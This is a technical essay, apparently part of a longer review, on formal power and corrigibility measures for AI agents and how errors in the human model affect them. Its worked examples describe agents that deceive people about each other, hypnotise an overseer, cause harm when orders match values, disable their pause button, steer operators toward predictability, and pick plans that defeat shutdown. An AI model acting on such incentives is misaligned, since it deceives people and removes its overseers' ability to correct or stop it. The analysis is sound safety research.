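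The 2025 paper justified the formula partly by convenience. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive most of it from explicit requirements. They require that a goal a person can attain equally well in two situations not affect which situation gives them more power, and that adding an unattainable goal change nothing. Together with some basic conditions, these requirements make power a function of a sum over goals. If discounting every goal by the same factor must never change which situation ranks higher, each term has to be the probability of attaining the goal, raised to a fixed exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring that power add up across unrelated situations. For example, someone who can choose between two meals and, separately, between four films has eight possible combinations, so their power is 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

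These requirements don't determine every part of the measure. The argument for ζ = 2 is that it has convenient formal properties, and Heitzig and Potham call their use of a simple discounted probability for V pragmatic. The 2026 version also counts the person's current state as an attained goal, so individual power can no longer be negative.

The measure gives the better plan a higher score, as it should. If we treat the percentages as probabilities of success, the original plan gives X = 0.4² + 1² = 1.16, or 0.21 bits, and the new one gives X = 0.9² + 0.99² = 1.79, or 0.84 bits. A robot that aims to increase the person's power therefore has a reason to tell them about the new plan.

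But a measure that allows trade-offs between goals can also increase when one goal becomes impossible. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of attaining either of two goals, whichever they choose. Then X = 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. If the robot makes one goal certain and the other impossible, X rises to 1. Measured power increases slightly, even though anyone who wanted the second goal can no longer attain it. Non-obstruction would forbid this. Heitzig and Potham chose this property deliberately, since they require power to increase when some probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one.

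The measure is much stricter about trades between people. With the suggested settings, the robot gives a situation a higher score when the sum of 1/X over everyone is smaller. Two people with one bit each have X = 2, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's X falls to 1, and the sum exceeds 1 however much the other person gains. The robot adds up these scores over time, giving later moments less weight. It favours actions with higher totals but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure might miss some aspect of power that strict maximisation would damage.

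### What the measure assumes about people

The 2025 model predicts what a person would do for each possible goal from four inputs:

- ν, the probability that the person acts out of habit.
- π⁰, what they do when they act out of habit, which also reflects social norms.
- β, the rationality parameter for their deliberate choices.
- μ, what they expect other people to do.

With probability ν, the person follows their habits. Otherwise they use the Boltzmann formula to choose an action, based on how likely they think each one is to achieve their goal. All four inputs can vary with the situation, so a person may be more rational when rested than when tired. Designers also have to choose the set of possible goals and how heavily the person discounts delay.

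The most unusual assumption is that the modelled person expects the robot to choose, from the actions its commitments allow, the one worst for that person's goal. Heitzig and Potham write that this is "not for realism" but to give the robot an incentive to make commitments.

In their example, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of the tasks has two buttons. If the robot has promised nothing, the modelled person expects neither button to work and presses one at random. Even if the robot secretly plans to respond sensibly to the buttons, the person gets what they want only half the time, so X = 2 × ¼ = ½ and they have −1 bit. If the robot ignores the buttons and does A, one goal is certain and the other impossible, which gives 0 bits. If it commits to doing A for the first button and B for the second, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. At β = 1 they have 0.10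 bits, which is still more than they have if the robot ignores the buttons. Below a β of about 0.88, the robot does better by this measure if it chooses a task itself.

The pessimism affects only how the modelled person behaves. When the robot calculates the person's chance of success, it uses its actual policy instead of the worst case. In the button example, a person without this pessimism would also press at random if they thought both tasks equally likely after either button. But the pessimism can introduce a large error. A real person who had used the robot for a year would probably know what each button does without a binding promise, yet the model would still predict that they press at random.

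The 2026 paper drops the worst-case rule. Heitzig and Potham now take as given a human model that is essentially pol. This model can depend on what the robot has done so far, but not on its secret plans. The robot still has an incentive to make commitments under a milder assumption, that people assign some probability to every action it hasn't ruled out.

This change lets designers use a realistic human model if they have one. They must find that model themselves, since the paper treats the training of the robot's world model as outside its scope. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. For example, if the model overestimates what people can do, the robot may credit them with power they can't use, and the critics' control panel would then score well.

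An accurate human model doesn't rule out manipulation either. The 2025 paper gives an example with two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each achieves their goal with probability ¾. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other person succeeds with probability ⅓. If both defect, each succeeds with probability ⅙. When they have correct beliefs about each other, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the robot can convince each that the other will defect, both will cooperate, because each expects a ⅓ chance of success from cooperating and only ⅙ from defecting. The sum of 1/X then falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the robot prefers to deceive them.

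Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what they actually do. They also think it debatable whether such deception is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. The original notion of corrigibility, by contrast, forbids deceiving the overseer whatever the benefits. The deception in this example concerns other people's behaviour, but the power measure has no separate rule protecting the overseer's beliefs about the robot.

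### The key and the door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld, a small simulated grid of square cells. A human wants to reach a green square but is behind a locked door they can't open. A robot can fetch a key and unlock the door. The robot has no information about this goal and treats every open cell as a place the human might want to reach.

In the first of two training phases, the program learned how a simulated human would move towards each possible goal. To speed up learning, it gave extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. In the second phase, it held that behaviour fixed while the robot learned which actions increase the human's long-term power. The exponent ζ was 2, and both the human and the robot discounted the future by 1% per step.

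Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times with different random seeds. Each time, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way so that the human could pass. It learned these actions because they increase the measure of the human's power. If opening the door doubles the number of cells that the human can reliably reach, their power rises by about one bit, wherever they want to go, but the robot would cancel that gain by standing in the doorway.

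This is good evidence that the objective can produce useful help without any information about the human's actual goal, but weaker evidence about how reliably the training works. If the training succeeded only 70% of the time, there would still be about a one in six chance of five successes in a row.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. The human in the gridworld came from the same training as that model, so the robot never encountered a person who behaved differently from its predictions. The five seeds varied the learning but not the assumptions about the human. A real person might not notice the open door, or might avoid it because the robot was moving nearby. Either would reduce the power the robot had actually given them without changing the robot's score.

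The gridworld also didn't test whether the robot accepts correction. The human could walk around but couldn't order the robot to stop, and the robot couldn't mislead the human. Heitzig and Potham use separate small models, each with its own assumptions about human error, to derive their predictions about pause buttons, requests for confirmation and the number of options to offer. They say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments are crucially needed. Their 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves the empirical work to a companion paper.

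## A measure built on counterfactual human values, and how it failed

Heitzig and Potham's measure rewards an agent for expanding what people can do, but has no term for what happens to their values. In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure that includes such a term, intended for an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes this goal as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the agent. Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong in places, and in 2025 he found that an agent maximising it would have a reason to ruin the world.

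### Power as a link between values and outcomes

For Harms, people have power over part of the world if their values shape it through their actions. He first compared the result of a person's action with the result of doing nothing. But suppose an AI reads Alice's values from her body language and arranges the world to suit her as soon as she does anything. By this comparison, she has a lot of power, even though it makes no difference which action she takes.

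Harms therefore separated the action from the values behind it. Let v be a value function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and let v′ be a second value function for comparison, drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q. Alice's local power is

local power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

In outcome d, Alice takes the action she would take if she had values v, but everything else responds as if she had values v′. In d′, she takes the action she would take with values v′, and everything else again responds as if she had v′. The formula scores both outcomes with v, so the two terms differ only in what Alice does. An AI that responds only to her body language therefore adds nothing to the difference.

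In Harms's example, Alice is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. The chance that she gets pizza is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and the chance of each other food is 0.1775. The first term is therefore

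0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

In the second term, Alice orders according to random values, so each food is equally likely to arrive and the average is (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3 = 31.2. With perfect servants, the first term rises to 70 and her local power to 56.7. If the servants ignore her orders and serve whatever her body language reveals as her favourite, both terms are 13.3 and her local power is zero.

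The 90% figure is a prediction about Alice. If she orders her favourite only 60% of the time and each other food 20% of the time, every non-zero result falls by more than half.

| Servants | Alice orders her favourite 90% of the time | Alice orders her favourite 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 31.2 | 14.7 |
| Perfect | 56.7 | 26.7 |
| Mind-readers | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that Alice orders her favourite and s the chance that the servants bring what she ordered. If mistakes are evenly split between the other two foods, local power is 150(p − ⅓)(s − ⅓). Replacing careless servants with perfect ones raises local power by 82% in both columns, so an agent with the wrong value of p would still know which servants are better for Alice.

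The wrong value of p can mislead an agent that has to choose between training the servants and helping Alice to order. If the servants start out careless, raising p by 0.1 adds 5.5 to local power in either column, while raising s by 0.1 adds 8.5 if p is 0.9 but only 4 if p is 0.6. The agent would therefore train the servants if it took p to be 0.9, but help Alice if it took p to be 0.6.

### Why the comparison values come from a fixed distribution

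Harms rejected one natural choice for Q, the agent's own prediction of what Alice values, because the agent could then raise her measured power by changing how predictable her values are.

Suppose there are only two dishes, and Alice always orders her favourite and always gets it. Her favourite is worth 1 and the other dish 0. If the agent thinks she prefers pizza with probability q, and draws both v and v′ from that prediction, her average power is 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.9 this is 0.18. If the agent scrambles her tastes until q = 0.5, it rises to 0.5, although she was already getting whatever she wanted. Where measured power is negative, the agent would gain by making her values more predictable instead.

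With a fixed Q, Alice's power in this example doesn't depend on what she's likely to want, so the agent gains nothing by scrambling her tastes. There are usually infinitely many value functions, and they can't all be equally likely, so Harms proposed giving simpler ones more weight. He admitted this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

The fixed distribution protects Alice's values but requires more from the human model. In the queen example, Harms lets each food's value be any whole number from −100 to 100, which gives 201³, or about 8.1 million, possible value functions. Alice has only one of these, but the measure, like non-obstruction, also requires predicting what she would order under each of the others.

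### From power to corrigibility

Power, without the "local", is the average of local power when v also comes from Q. Harms then defines the empowerment of an agent's policy π as

empowerment(π) = expected power under π − expected power under π₀,

where π₀ is the null policy, under which the agent does nothing. In the queen example, average power is about 23.5 with careless servants and 42.7 with perfect ones. An agent that turns the first kind into the second therefore has an empowerment of 19.2.

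This already discourages some manipulation. If the agent forces Alice to order pizza whatever she wants, her order no longer depends on her values, the two terms become equal, and her power is zero. But an agent that only maximised empowerment would have no objection to reshaping her values if that increased her power. Harms therefore multiplied empowerment by a second factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V given π), P(V given π₀)).

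The similarity term, sim, compares the probability distribution over Alice's values under the agent's policy with the distribution if the agent did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. Harms suggests exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

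A modelled human enters this formula in several places.

| Quantity | Does it need a prediction about people? |
|---|---|
| The values v and v′ | No, because the designers fix Q |
| Alice's action if she had values v | Yes |
| Alice's action if she had values v′ | Yes |
| The outcome of each action | Yes, if it depends on her body language or on other people |
| The situation she is in under π and under π₀ | Yes, because people react to the agent or to its absence |
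| Her actual values under π and under π₀ | Yes |

Harms multiplied the two factors because he had no principled way to weigh a given change in values against empowerment, but multiplying them still implies a particular trade-off. Suppose the agent can train the servants and also hypnotise Alice so that she never orders the wrong dish, which would raise empowerment from 19.2 to 26.8. As a side effect, the hypnosis raises the chance that she prefers pizza to cake from 50% to 80%. With Harms's suggested formula, similarity falls to 0.82 and the policy scores about 22, which is higher than 19.2, so the agent hypnotises her.

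On the three-step shutdown problem, the measure produces roughly the behaviour Harms wanted. Even an agent that is nearly certain its overseer wants it to shut down does not shut down on its first move, because it could then no longer respond to whatever the overseer asks. It keeps the overseer's values intact, helps them express what they want, and shuts down when they ask. This version leaves out the work the agent is supposed to do before the request.

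### Objections to the similarity term

Harms raised the first objection himself. An agent that talks to its overseer about the history of philosophy may change the overseer's values, and the similarity term penalises this just as it penalises brainwashing. The agent may even score better by brainwashing people to undo anything they have learned from it, since that moves their values back towards what they would have been without it. Harms said he didn't know of a better formula, and that the field still needed a measure that separates unwelcome changes in values from growth people would endorse.

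A critic pointed out that the term also stops an agent from defending people against manipulation by others. When a propagandist would change an overseer's mind if the agent did nothing, blocking the propaganda makes the overseer's values differ from those under the null policy. That lowers the agent's score, perhaps even if the overseer asked for protection. Harms agreed and added that the agent couldn't safely give the overseer a fortress to keep propagandists out, and might end up manipulating the overseer on the propagandists' behalf.

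It's also hard to work out what people would value if the agent did nothing. They would probably switch off an idle AI and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values over the following years, the similarity term rewards the real agent for producing the same change.

The critic also objected more broadly that people had hoped corrigibility would let designers avoid having to understand human values, yet this measure has to predict those values in order to protect them. Harms conceded that the agent would have to develop at least a rough understanding of them. He still thought corrigibility was useful because the designers wouldn't need to supply that understanding in advance.

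### Comparing one moment at a time

Harms replied to the objection about propagandists by shortening the comparison. In the new version, the agent has a hypothetical 1 in 10³⁰ chance every minute of freezing for that minute. The similarity term would then depend on what people would value if the agent froze now, rather than if it had never acted. A one-minute freeze hardly affects the protection a fortress provides, so the agent can build one on request, even if the overseer's values end up very different from what propaganda would have made them.

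Harms had other reasons to focus the measure on the present. If the agent averages its score over all times, an order given on Monday to make paperclips still counts on Friday, even if the overseer has repeatedly withdrawn it. The agent may also refuse to shut down, because later overseers would lose a powerful tool. Evidence about what those overseers will actually want can't change this, because the formula draws their values from Q. Harms proposed that the agent instead weight each moment by how likely it is to be the present.

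The shorter comparison penalises slow manipulation less, however. If the agent's influence during each minute reduces similarity to 0.999, the agent loses only 0.1% of its score at any moment. Over a day, 1,440 such reductions compound to a similarity of about 0.24, which the original comparison would have penalised heavily. An agent that cares only about the present has no reason either to manipulate tomorrow's overseer or to avoid doing so. Harms suggested adding a penalty for manipulation that covers nearby moments, but did not work out what it should be.

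### Obedience in the wrong cases

In 2025, Harms reported a flaw in the definition of power, which he had noticed while working through a toy problem. His explanation assumes, for simplicity, that the human's action reveals exactly which values produced it and that the agent can bring about any outcome.

The agent's behaviour is then a function f with two inputs, the values the person has and the values their action reveals. If Alice prefers cake but orders pizza, the outcome is f(cake, pizza). Power becomes

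power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))],

where v and v′ are independent draws from Q. In the first term, the person has values v′ but acts as someone with values v would. In the second, their action matches their values.

Harms expected an agent maximising this measure to do what people request through their actions, since the first term rewards it for satisfying v and the action is its only evidence of v. But the agent can also check whether the action matches the person's values. It obeys if the action doesn't match them, but if it does, the agent makes the outcome as bad as possible for as many value functions as possible.

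A small version of the queen example shows why this scores well. Suppose Q contains three equally likely value functions, for people whose favourite food is pizza, cake or broccoli. Each function assigns 1 to the favourite, 0 to the other foods and −10 to a famine. An honest agent always serves what the person orders. A treacherous agent causes a famine if the order matches the person's values, and otherwise serves the order.

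| Draws from Q | Probability | Honest agent | Treacherous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | ⅓ | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | ⅔ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 7.33 |

If the two draws are the same, the terms cancel and the famine doesn't lower the treacherous agent's score. If they differ, the agent serves the order in the first term and gets credit for it. The famine appears only in the second term, where the minus sign turns it into a gain. The treacherous agent scores 11 times as much as the honest one, but it causes a famine when a real Alice orders what she wants.

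The same thing happens in general. Take any value function w and collect every place in the formula where f(w, w) appears, which is the outcome for a person who has values w and acts on them. Its total contribution to power is

−Q(w) × Σ Q(v) v(f(w, w)), summed over every v other than w.

The person's own opinion of the outcome cancels out, and everyone else's counts negatively. The agent therefore scores highest when people who act on their own values get outcomes that most other value functions rate as terrible. Harms suggests that the agent would make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage, and perhaps torture people too.

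The similarity term does not prevent this, because the agent can cause the famine after Alice has ordered, without changing her values. The treacherous agent does this even though it knows exactly what Alice values and what she would order under any other values. If it wrongly believed that she preferred cake, it would do less harm, because it would treat her order for pizza as a mismatch and bring her the pizza. Designers could therefore test the human model against thousands of real people, find no errors, and still build this agent. A better human model would reduce the exploitation of prediction errors, but it would not fix this flaw.

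### Two patches

The simplest fix is to delete the second term and maximise E[v(f(v′, v))]. In the example, the honest agent then scores 1 and the treacherous agent −2.67, so causing a famine no longer raises the score. Harms worried that if the human's action left their values unclear, the agent would have more reason to serve typical values. If most of these are better served by an agent with more resources, it might accumulate power until the human clarified what they wanted.

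The deletion also leaves very little weight on what happens to people who act on their own values. The two draws match a third of the time in the small example, but only about once in 8.1 million draws with the value functions from Harms's original version. If designers estimated the patched measure from 10,000 rollouts, there would be about a 0.1% chance that even one of them included a person acting on their own values, as real people usually do.

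The second patch keeps the subtraction but draws a third value function, v*, for the second term:

E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′))].

The action in the second term now matches the person's values only by chance, just as in the first, so the agent gains nothing by checking for a match. But it still gains by making outcomes worse for people with other values. When Alice orders pizza, the agent could serve it and then burn down the bakeries and the broccoli fields. If pizza lovers still value this at 1 and everyone else values it at −10, the agent scores 7.33 again. Alice would get the pizza she wanted, but she would suffer if her tastes changed. Harms had noticed this incentive in 2024 and called it somewhat worrying.

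He rejected the second patch because it made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign and still didn't cleanly express what power is. He also noted that designers can't remove a causal link by leaving it out of a formula. If an agent chooses its policy assuming that its behaviour doesn't depend on people's values, when in fact it does, nobody knows what it will do. He gave up on the formula except as an example of what can go wrong, but still thought corrigibility was the right target.

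Nobody found the flaw for about a year, although a few lines of algebra are enough to show it. Harms acknowledged that few people had checked the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the institute had examined it seriously. Potham and Harms had meanwhile cited the 2024 work in a research plan that included training agents to maximise a formal corrigibility metric by interacting with simulated overseers. The successful runs would then have been used to train language models. If the metric had been Harms's formula, the treacherous agent's runs would have counted as successful. Harms had argued in 2024 against putting his formula at the centre of any such training, and preferred training systems to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour.

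In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms (2026) still defends formal definitions, saying that they have a limited role in building current AI systems but are extremely valuable for testing intuitions. The failure of his measure supports this view, since the algebra revealed a consequence that wasn't apparent from his informal idea of power.

Harms awarded Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu $20,000 for an eight-week attempt at a new formal definition of corrigibility, though he was unsure they would make headway (*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, 2026). They plan to base it on things researchers can observe, such as written instructions to AI systems and transcripts of people correcting them, and to check their proofs by computer. A measure based on such records could need fewer predictions about imaginary people, but the records, like the chatbot's log, can't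 show how people would have responded in situations that didn't occur.

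## What an error in the human model does to the agent's choice

An agent that maximises Harms's formula does harm even if it predicts people perfectly. With Heitzig and Potham's power measure and with shutdown instructability, much of the risk comes from the agent's predictions. Some wrong predictions only make a score inaccurate, but others lead the agent to choose a plan that leaves its overseer unable to control it.

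### When the overseer misses a shutdown

Carey and Everitt's proof of benefit requires the human to request shutdown whenever their information calls for it. Suppose instead that the human fails to do so with probability d. The agent still obeys every request, and shutting it down still leaves the human with an average utility of at least zero.

The proof replaced U with U_stop in every case. That step still works wherever continuing is at least as good as stopping, and wherever the human asks for shutdown and the agent complies. It fails only where the human should have asked and didn't. Let L be the largest amount by which continuing can be worse than stopping in such a case. The missed shutdowns then lower expected utility by at most dL:

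E[U] ≥ E[U_stop] − dL ≥ −dL.

For the chatbot that respects and obeys a user with β = 1, the vigilance probability is 0.87, so d is about 0.13. A missed shutdown lowers utility by 1, so the bound is −0.13. The true expected utility is higher, at 0.23, because the bound leaves out the value of conversations that users enjoy.

If designers can keep d to 0.001, the chatbot's missed shutdowns cause an average loss of at most 0.001. For a system whose worst missed shutdown causes a loss of a million, the same d allows an average loss of up to 1,000. If nobody can put a limit on L, no value of d above zero guarantees a limit on the average loss. Any error in predicting d is also multiplied by L. If designers use the human model to estimate d at 0.001 but the true value is 0.011, the limit on the average loss is higher than they think by 0.01 × L.

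Nayebi proves a bound that looks similar. It allows for an agent that has learned its utility function imperfectly, so that its score for any course of events may be wrong by up to ε_model. The agent may also plan imperfectly and fall short of the best possible score by up to ε_ctrl. The probability that it bypasses the human, lies or does something irreversible is then at most

C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

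C depends on three safety margins, one for each kind of failure. Each margin is the smallest amount by which that kind of failure lowers the agent's true score. Margins of 40, 20 and 10 give C = 1/40 + 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.175. If the agent plans perfectly and ε_model is 0.01, the probability of a failure is at most 0.7%. If no outcome of the task has a utility below −B, the human's expected utility is at least −B times that probability.

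Nayebi's "model error", ε_model, measures mistakes about the utility function, not about the overseer. The proof averages over the overseer's real behaviour throughout and assumes the overseer is vigilant. An agent that mispredicts its overseer might plan badly and so have a larger ε_ctrl, but Nayebi doesn't derive how much larger.

One of Nayebi's examples shows why the assumption matters. An overseer approves every action, each action is worth −2, and stopping is worth −1. The agent waits for approval and tells the truth, and both error terms can be zero, yet the human gets −2. Stopping is harmful in this example too, but the human would still get −2 if it were worth 0. To cover an inattentive overseer, the bound would have to subtract a further dL.

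The bound also weakens quickly over repeated rounds. With a discount factor of 0.3, meaning each round counts for 0.3 times as much as the one before, ten rounds multiply the bound by about 73,000, so it is informative only if the errors are tiny. To meet the bound's conditions, designers have to clip the rewards as well as adjust the weights, unless the discount factor is below one third.

### Errors that cancel

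An agent chooses by comparing scores, so the scores can contain large errors without leading to a bad choice. Suppose plan A is really worth 5 and plan B is worth 4. If the human model adds 3 to both, the scores are 8 and 7, and the agent still picks A. If the model adds 3 only to B, the scores are 5 and 7, and the agent picks B. The loss from a wrong choice is at most the error on the chosen plan minus the error on the best one.

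An equal error on every plan matters if the agent also has an option that doesn't involve the human. This is why the robot in the off-switch game may bypass a human it underrates. The error also matters if designers set a threshold, such as a predicted vigilance of at least 0.99, because it can let every plan through or rule every plan out.

A single mistake about the person can also affect some plans more than others. Heitzig and Potham derive three predictions about how a robot that increases human power would behave, and each depends on one number that describes the human.

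### How many options to offer

In the simplest of these models, the robot chooses how many options, k, to give a person. Each option leads to a different outcome, and the person wants one of them. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the right option with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so their power in bits is

log₂[k × (e^β / (e^β + k − 1))^ζ].

A longer menu puts more goals within reach but makes the person more likely to choose wrongly. The two effects balance at

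k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options for a person with β = 3 but about 6 for a person with β = 2. The table shows what happens if the robot assumes β = 3 when the person's β is actually 2.

| Options | Predicted chance of choosing correctly | Predicted power | Real chance of choosing correctly | Real power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 bits | 0.88 | 0.6 bits |
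| 6 | 0.80 | 1.9 bits | 0.60 | 1.1 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.4 bits | 0.29 | 0.7 bits |

The robot offers 19 options and reports that the person has 2.4 bits of power. The person actually gets 0.7 bits, barely more than a menu of two options would give them. The report is therefore 1.7 bits too high, but the person loses only 0.4 bits from the robot's wrong choice of menu, because the best menu would have given them only 1.1 bits.

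The opposite mistake is about as bad. If the robot assumes that β is 2 when it is really 3, it offers six options and the person gets 1.9 bits instead of 2.4. They find what they want 80% of the time, but the options leave out many things they might have wanted.

### How often to ask for confirmation

Suppose a person wants a robot to do either task A or task B, and presses the wrong button with some fixed probability at each step. The robot can act on the first order or commit to asking for one or more confirmations. If the person fails to confirm, the process starts again. Confirmations catch mistakes but take time, and in Heitzig and Potham's example each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%.

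Let m be the mistake rate, γ the discount factor and k the number of times the person has to give the order, including the original one. The person's discounted chance of getting the right task is

γ^k (1 − m)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − m)^k − m^k)).

With γ = 0.99, this formula gives the following choices.

| Assumed mistake rate | Confirmations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 0 |

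The number falls again at high mistake rates because the person often fails to confirm a correct order, and at a 50% mistake rate their answers carry no information.

If the robot assumes a mistake rate of 1% and the real rate is 10%, it acts on the first order and does the wrong task one time in ten. Asking for one confirmation would reduce that to about one time in 80. The result also depends on how the model counts delay. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version doesn't discount for the first round of questions, and at a mistake rate of 10% its robot asks for two confirmations instead of one.

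A more serious error is to assume that a person's mistakes on separate presses are independent. Someone who has misread the labels will confirm the wrong order every time. If all of a person's mistakes are like this, a robot that asks for one confirmation predicts a score of 0.96, but the true figure is 0.88. The confirmation takes time and catches no mistakes, so the score would have been higher without it, at 0.89. Designers could make this error even if they measured the 10% mistake rate perfectly.

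### Whether to leave the pause button on

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can disable its own pause button. In their numerical example, the person's power is measured by X, the sum over goals before the logarithm is taken. X is 100 while the robot is running and 90 during a pause. A working pause button adds 1 to X, because pausing the robot might itself be one of the person's goals.

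The robot therefore compares a permanent gain of 1 with a loss of 10 during pauses. If it expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step, leaving the button on is worthwhile when p is below roughly 10%. The measure gives extra weight to moments of low power, which lowers the threshold to about 9%.

Suppose the person would pause the robot 8% of the time. A robot with a perfect model of the person leaves the button on, but one that predicts 10% disables it. The second robot won't discover its mistake by watching the person, because the person can no longer press the button.

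The robot's estimate of its own usefulness matters just as much. If it thinks X falls to 80 during a pause, the threshold drops to about 4%. It has even more reason to disable a button that would destroy it, because it could never help again. With these numbers, it leaves that button on only if it expects the person to use it less than about once in a thousand steps.

The proof assumes the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. At predictions of 8% and 10%, the scores for leaving the button on and disabling it differ by only about 0.1%. A robot that maximises softly, as Heitzig and Potham recommend, would choose between them almost at random.

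This model leaves out the main reason to have a pause button, which is to prevent harm. The robot in the model always helps, so every pause is a loss. If a real robot malfunctioned often, its overseer would pause it often, and a robot that reasoned as in this model would count those pauses as a reason to disable the button. Soares and colleagues set out to remove that incentive.

### How the agent comes to prefer an overrated plan

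In the pause example, the robot has only a few options. An agent that can choose among many plans is more likely to find one that its human model overrates.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and can keep the operator informed in two ways. Under plan A, it sounds an alarm when something looks wrong. Under plan B, it sends a detailed report every minute. In the agent's model of humans, people read everything they receive, but the real operator soon stops reading the reports.

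The agent's work goes well 90% of the time, which is worth 1. The other 10% of the time, continuing is worth −100 and shutting down is worth 0. Let v be the chance that the operator requests shutdown when the work is going badly. If the operator never stops the agent unnecessarily, the expected value of a plan is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × (1 − v) × 100 = 0.9 − 10(1 − v).

| Plan | Predicted v | Predicted value | Real v | Real value |
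|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarm | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| B: reports | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −1.10 |

The agent picks B and expects 0.85, but the real value is −1.1. Under plan B, the operator misses a necessary shutdown in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all cases. With d = 0.02 and L = 100, the weakened guarantee allows a loss of up to 2, so this result is within it. Requiring a predicted v of at least 0.95 wouldn't have helped, because both plans would pass.

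An agent that picks the plan with the highest score can exploit a flaw in its human model without knowing the flaw is there. Suppose the model rates 99% of plans correctly but overrates the rest so badly that they outscore all the others. An agent that compares ten randomly chosen plans has about a 10% chance of picking an overrated one. With 1,000 plans, it is almost certain to pick one. A more thorough search therefore makes the outcome worse, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

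This differs from picking a plan that did well in simulation by luck. More rollouts reduce the effect of luck, but in the plant example they would only make the agent more confident in the 0.85.

Developers of language models face the same problem with reward models, which predict how people will judge a system's answers. Training a system to maximize the predicted score can produce repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says a reward model needs to remain reliable in the regions that "optimization will actively seek out", as well as on existing data. It recommends methods that lower the score where the reward model's estimate is less trustworthy.

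Such a penalty could work in the plant. Suppose the operator has used alarms for years but has never worked with the reports. If the designers subtract 0.1 from the predicted v of any untried plan, B's predicted value falls to −0.15 and the agent picks A. If they subtract only 0.02, B's predicted value is 0.65 and the agent still picks B. To choose the right penalty, the designers would need to estimate roughly how wrong the model might be about untried plans.

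### No data on behaviour that nobody has seen

Years of records from plan A could establish that the operator catches 98% of faults when an alarm sounds, but they contain no responses to plan B's reports. The 0.995 figure for plan B is an extrapolation from how people behave in other situations, and more data from plan A could not test it.

The designers could try plan B on the operator and correct the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests a similar procedure for reward models. Designers train the reward model on the human feedback they have, let the agent optimise against it, and show people what the agent does. People's corrections go into the next round of training, so their effort is directed at the errors the agent is currently exploiting.

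In the plant, one round of this would probably reveal that the prediction for plan B was wrong. The agent would then move to the plan with the next most favorable prediction, which might also be untried. A live trial of plan B would also be expensive, since the operator would miss a fifth of the faults and each missed fault costs 100. A training exercise would be safer, but operators who know they are in one may read the reports more carefully.

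Manipulation is even harder to test this way, because designers can't observe how people respond to it without manipulating them. Yet the vigilance constraint requires predictions for manipulative policies too.

Even plentiful data may fail to correct a wrong model if the agent's own behaviour determines which data it sees. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that can give honest or sycophantic answers. The agent settles on whichever of its available models best fits its own experience, but none of them is quite right. If honest answers earn a reward 80% of the time and sycophantic ones 60%, an agent with a correct model would learn to be honest. In the paper's example, sycophancy can persist as a stable habit even though honesty is rewarded more often. This is ruled out only if sycophancy earns a reward less than half the time and honesty more than half the time.

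### Changing people to fit the model

An agent can also raise its score by making people easier to predict. Heitzig and Potham point out that β can vary with the situation, so their robot has an incentive to choose situations where β is high. The robot could design a clearer control panel or let a tired operator rest, but it might also move the operator to routine work that rarely requires thought.

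The robot also needs to estimate β. Heitzig and Potham suggest doing this from observations, and cite research on classifying people's mental workload from brain recordings. A robot that learned to alter the recordings would get credit for raising β without making anyone more reliable.

A penalty for uncertain predictions, which protects against plan B, can strengthen the incentive. Suppose one operator uses their own judgement and catches 98% of faults, while another follows a checklist and catches 96%. The model predicts both correctly, but the designers subtract 0.03 for the first operator, who is harder to predict. The agent then values working with the first operator at 0.4 and with the second at 0.5. If it can influence how its operator works, it will encourage them to follow the checklist.

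The robot's incentive to give people false beliefs about each other also depends on a prediction. In the 2025 example, it tells each of two people that the other will defect because its model predicts that both will then cooperate. But people who expect someone to defect may well defect themselves. The robot wants to lower the sum of 1/X, which is 10 without the deception. The deception lowers it to 3.6 if both people cooperate but raises it to 72 if both defect. If more than about 9% of deceived pairs defected and the rest cooperated, the deception would raise the average.

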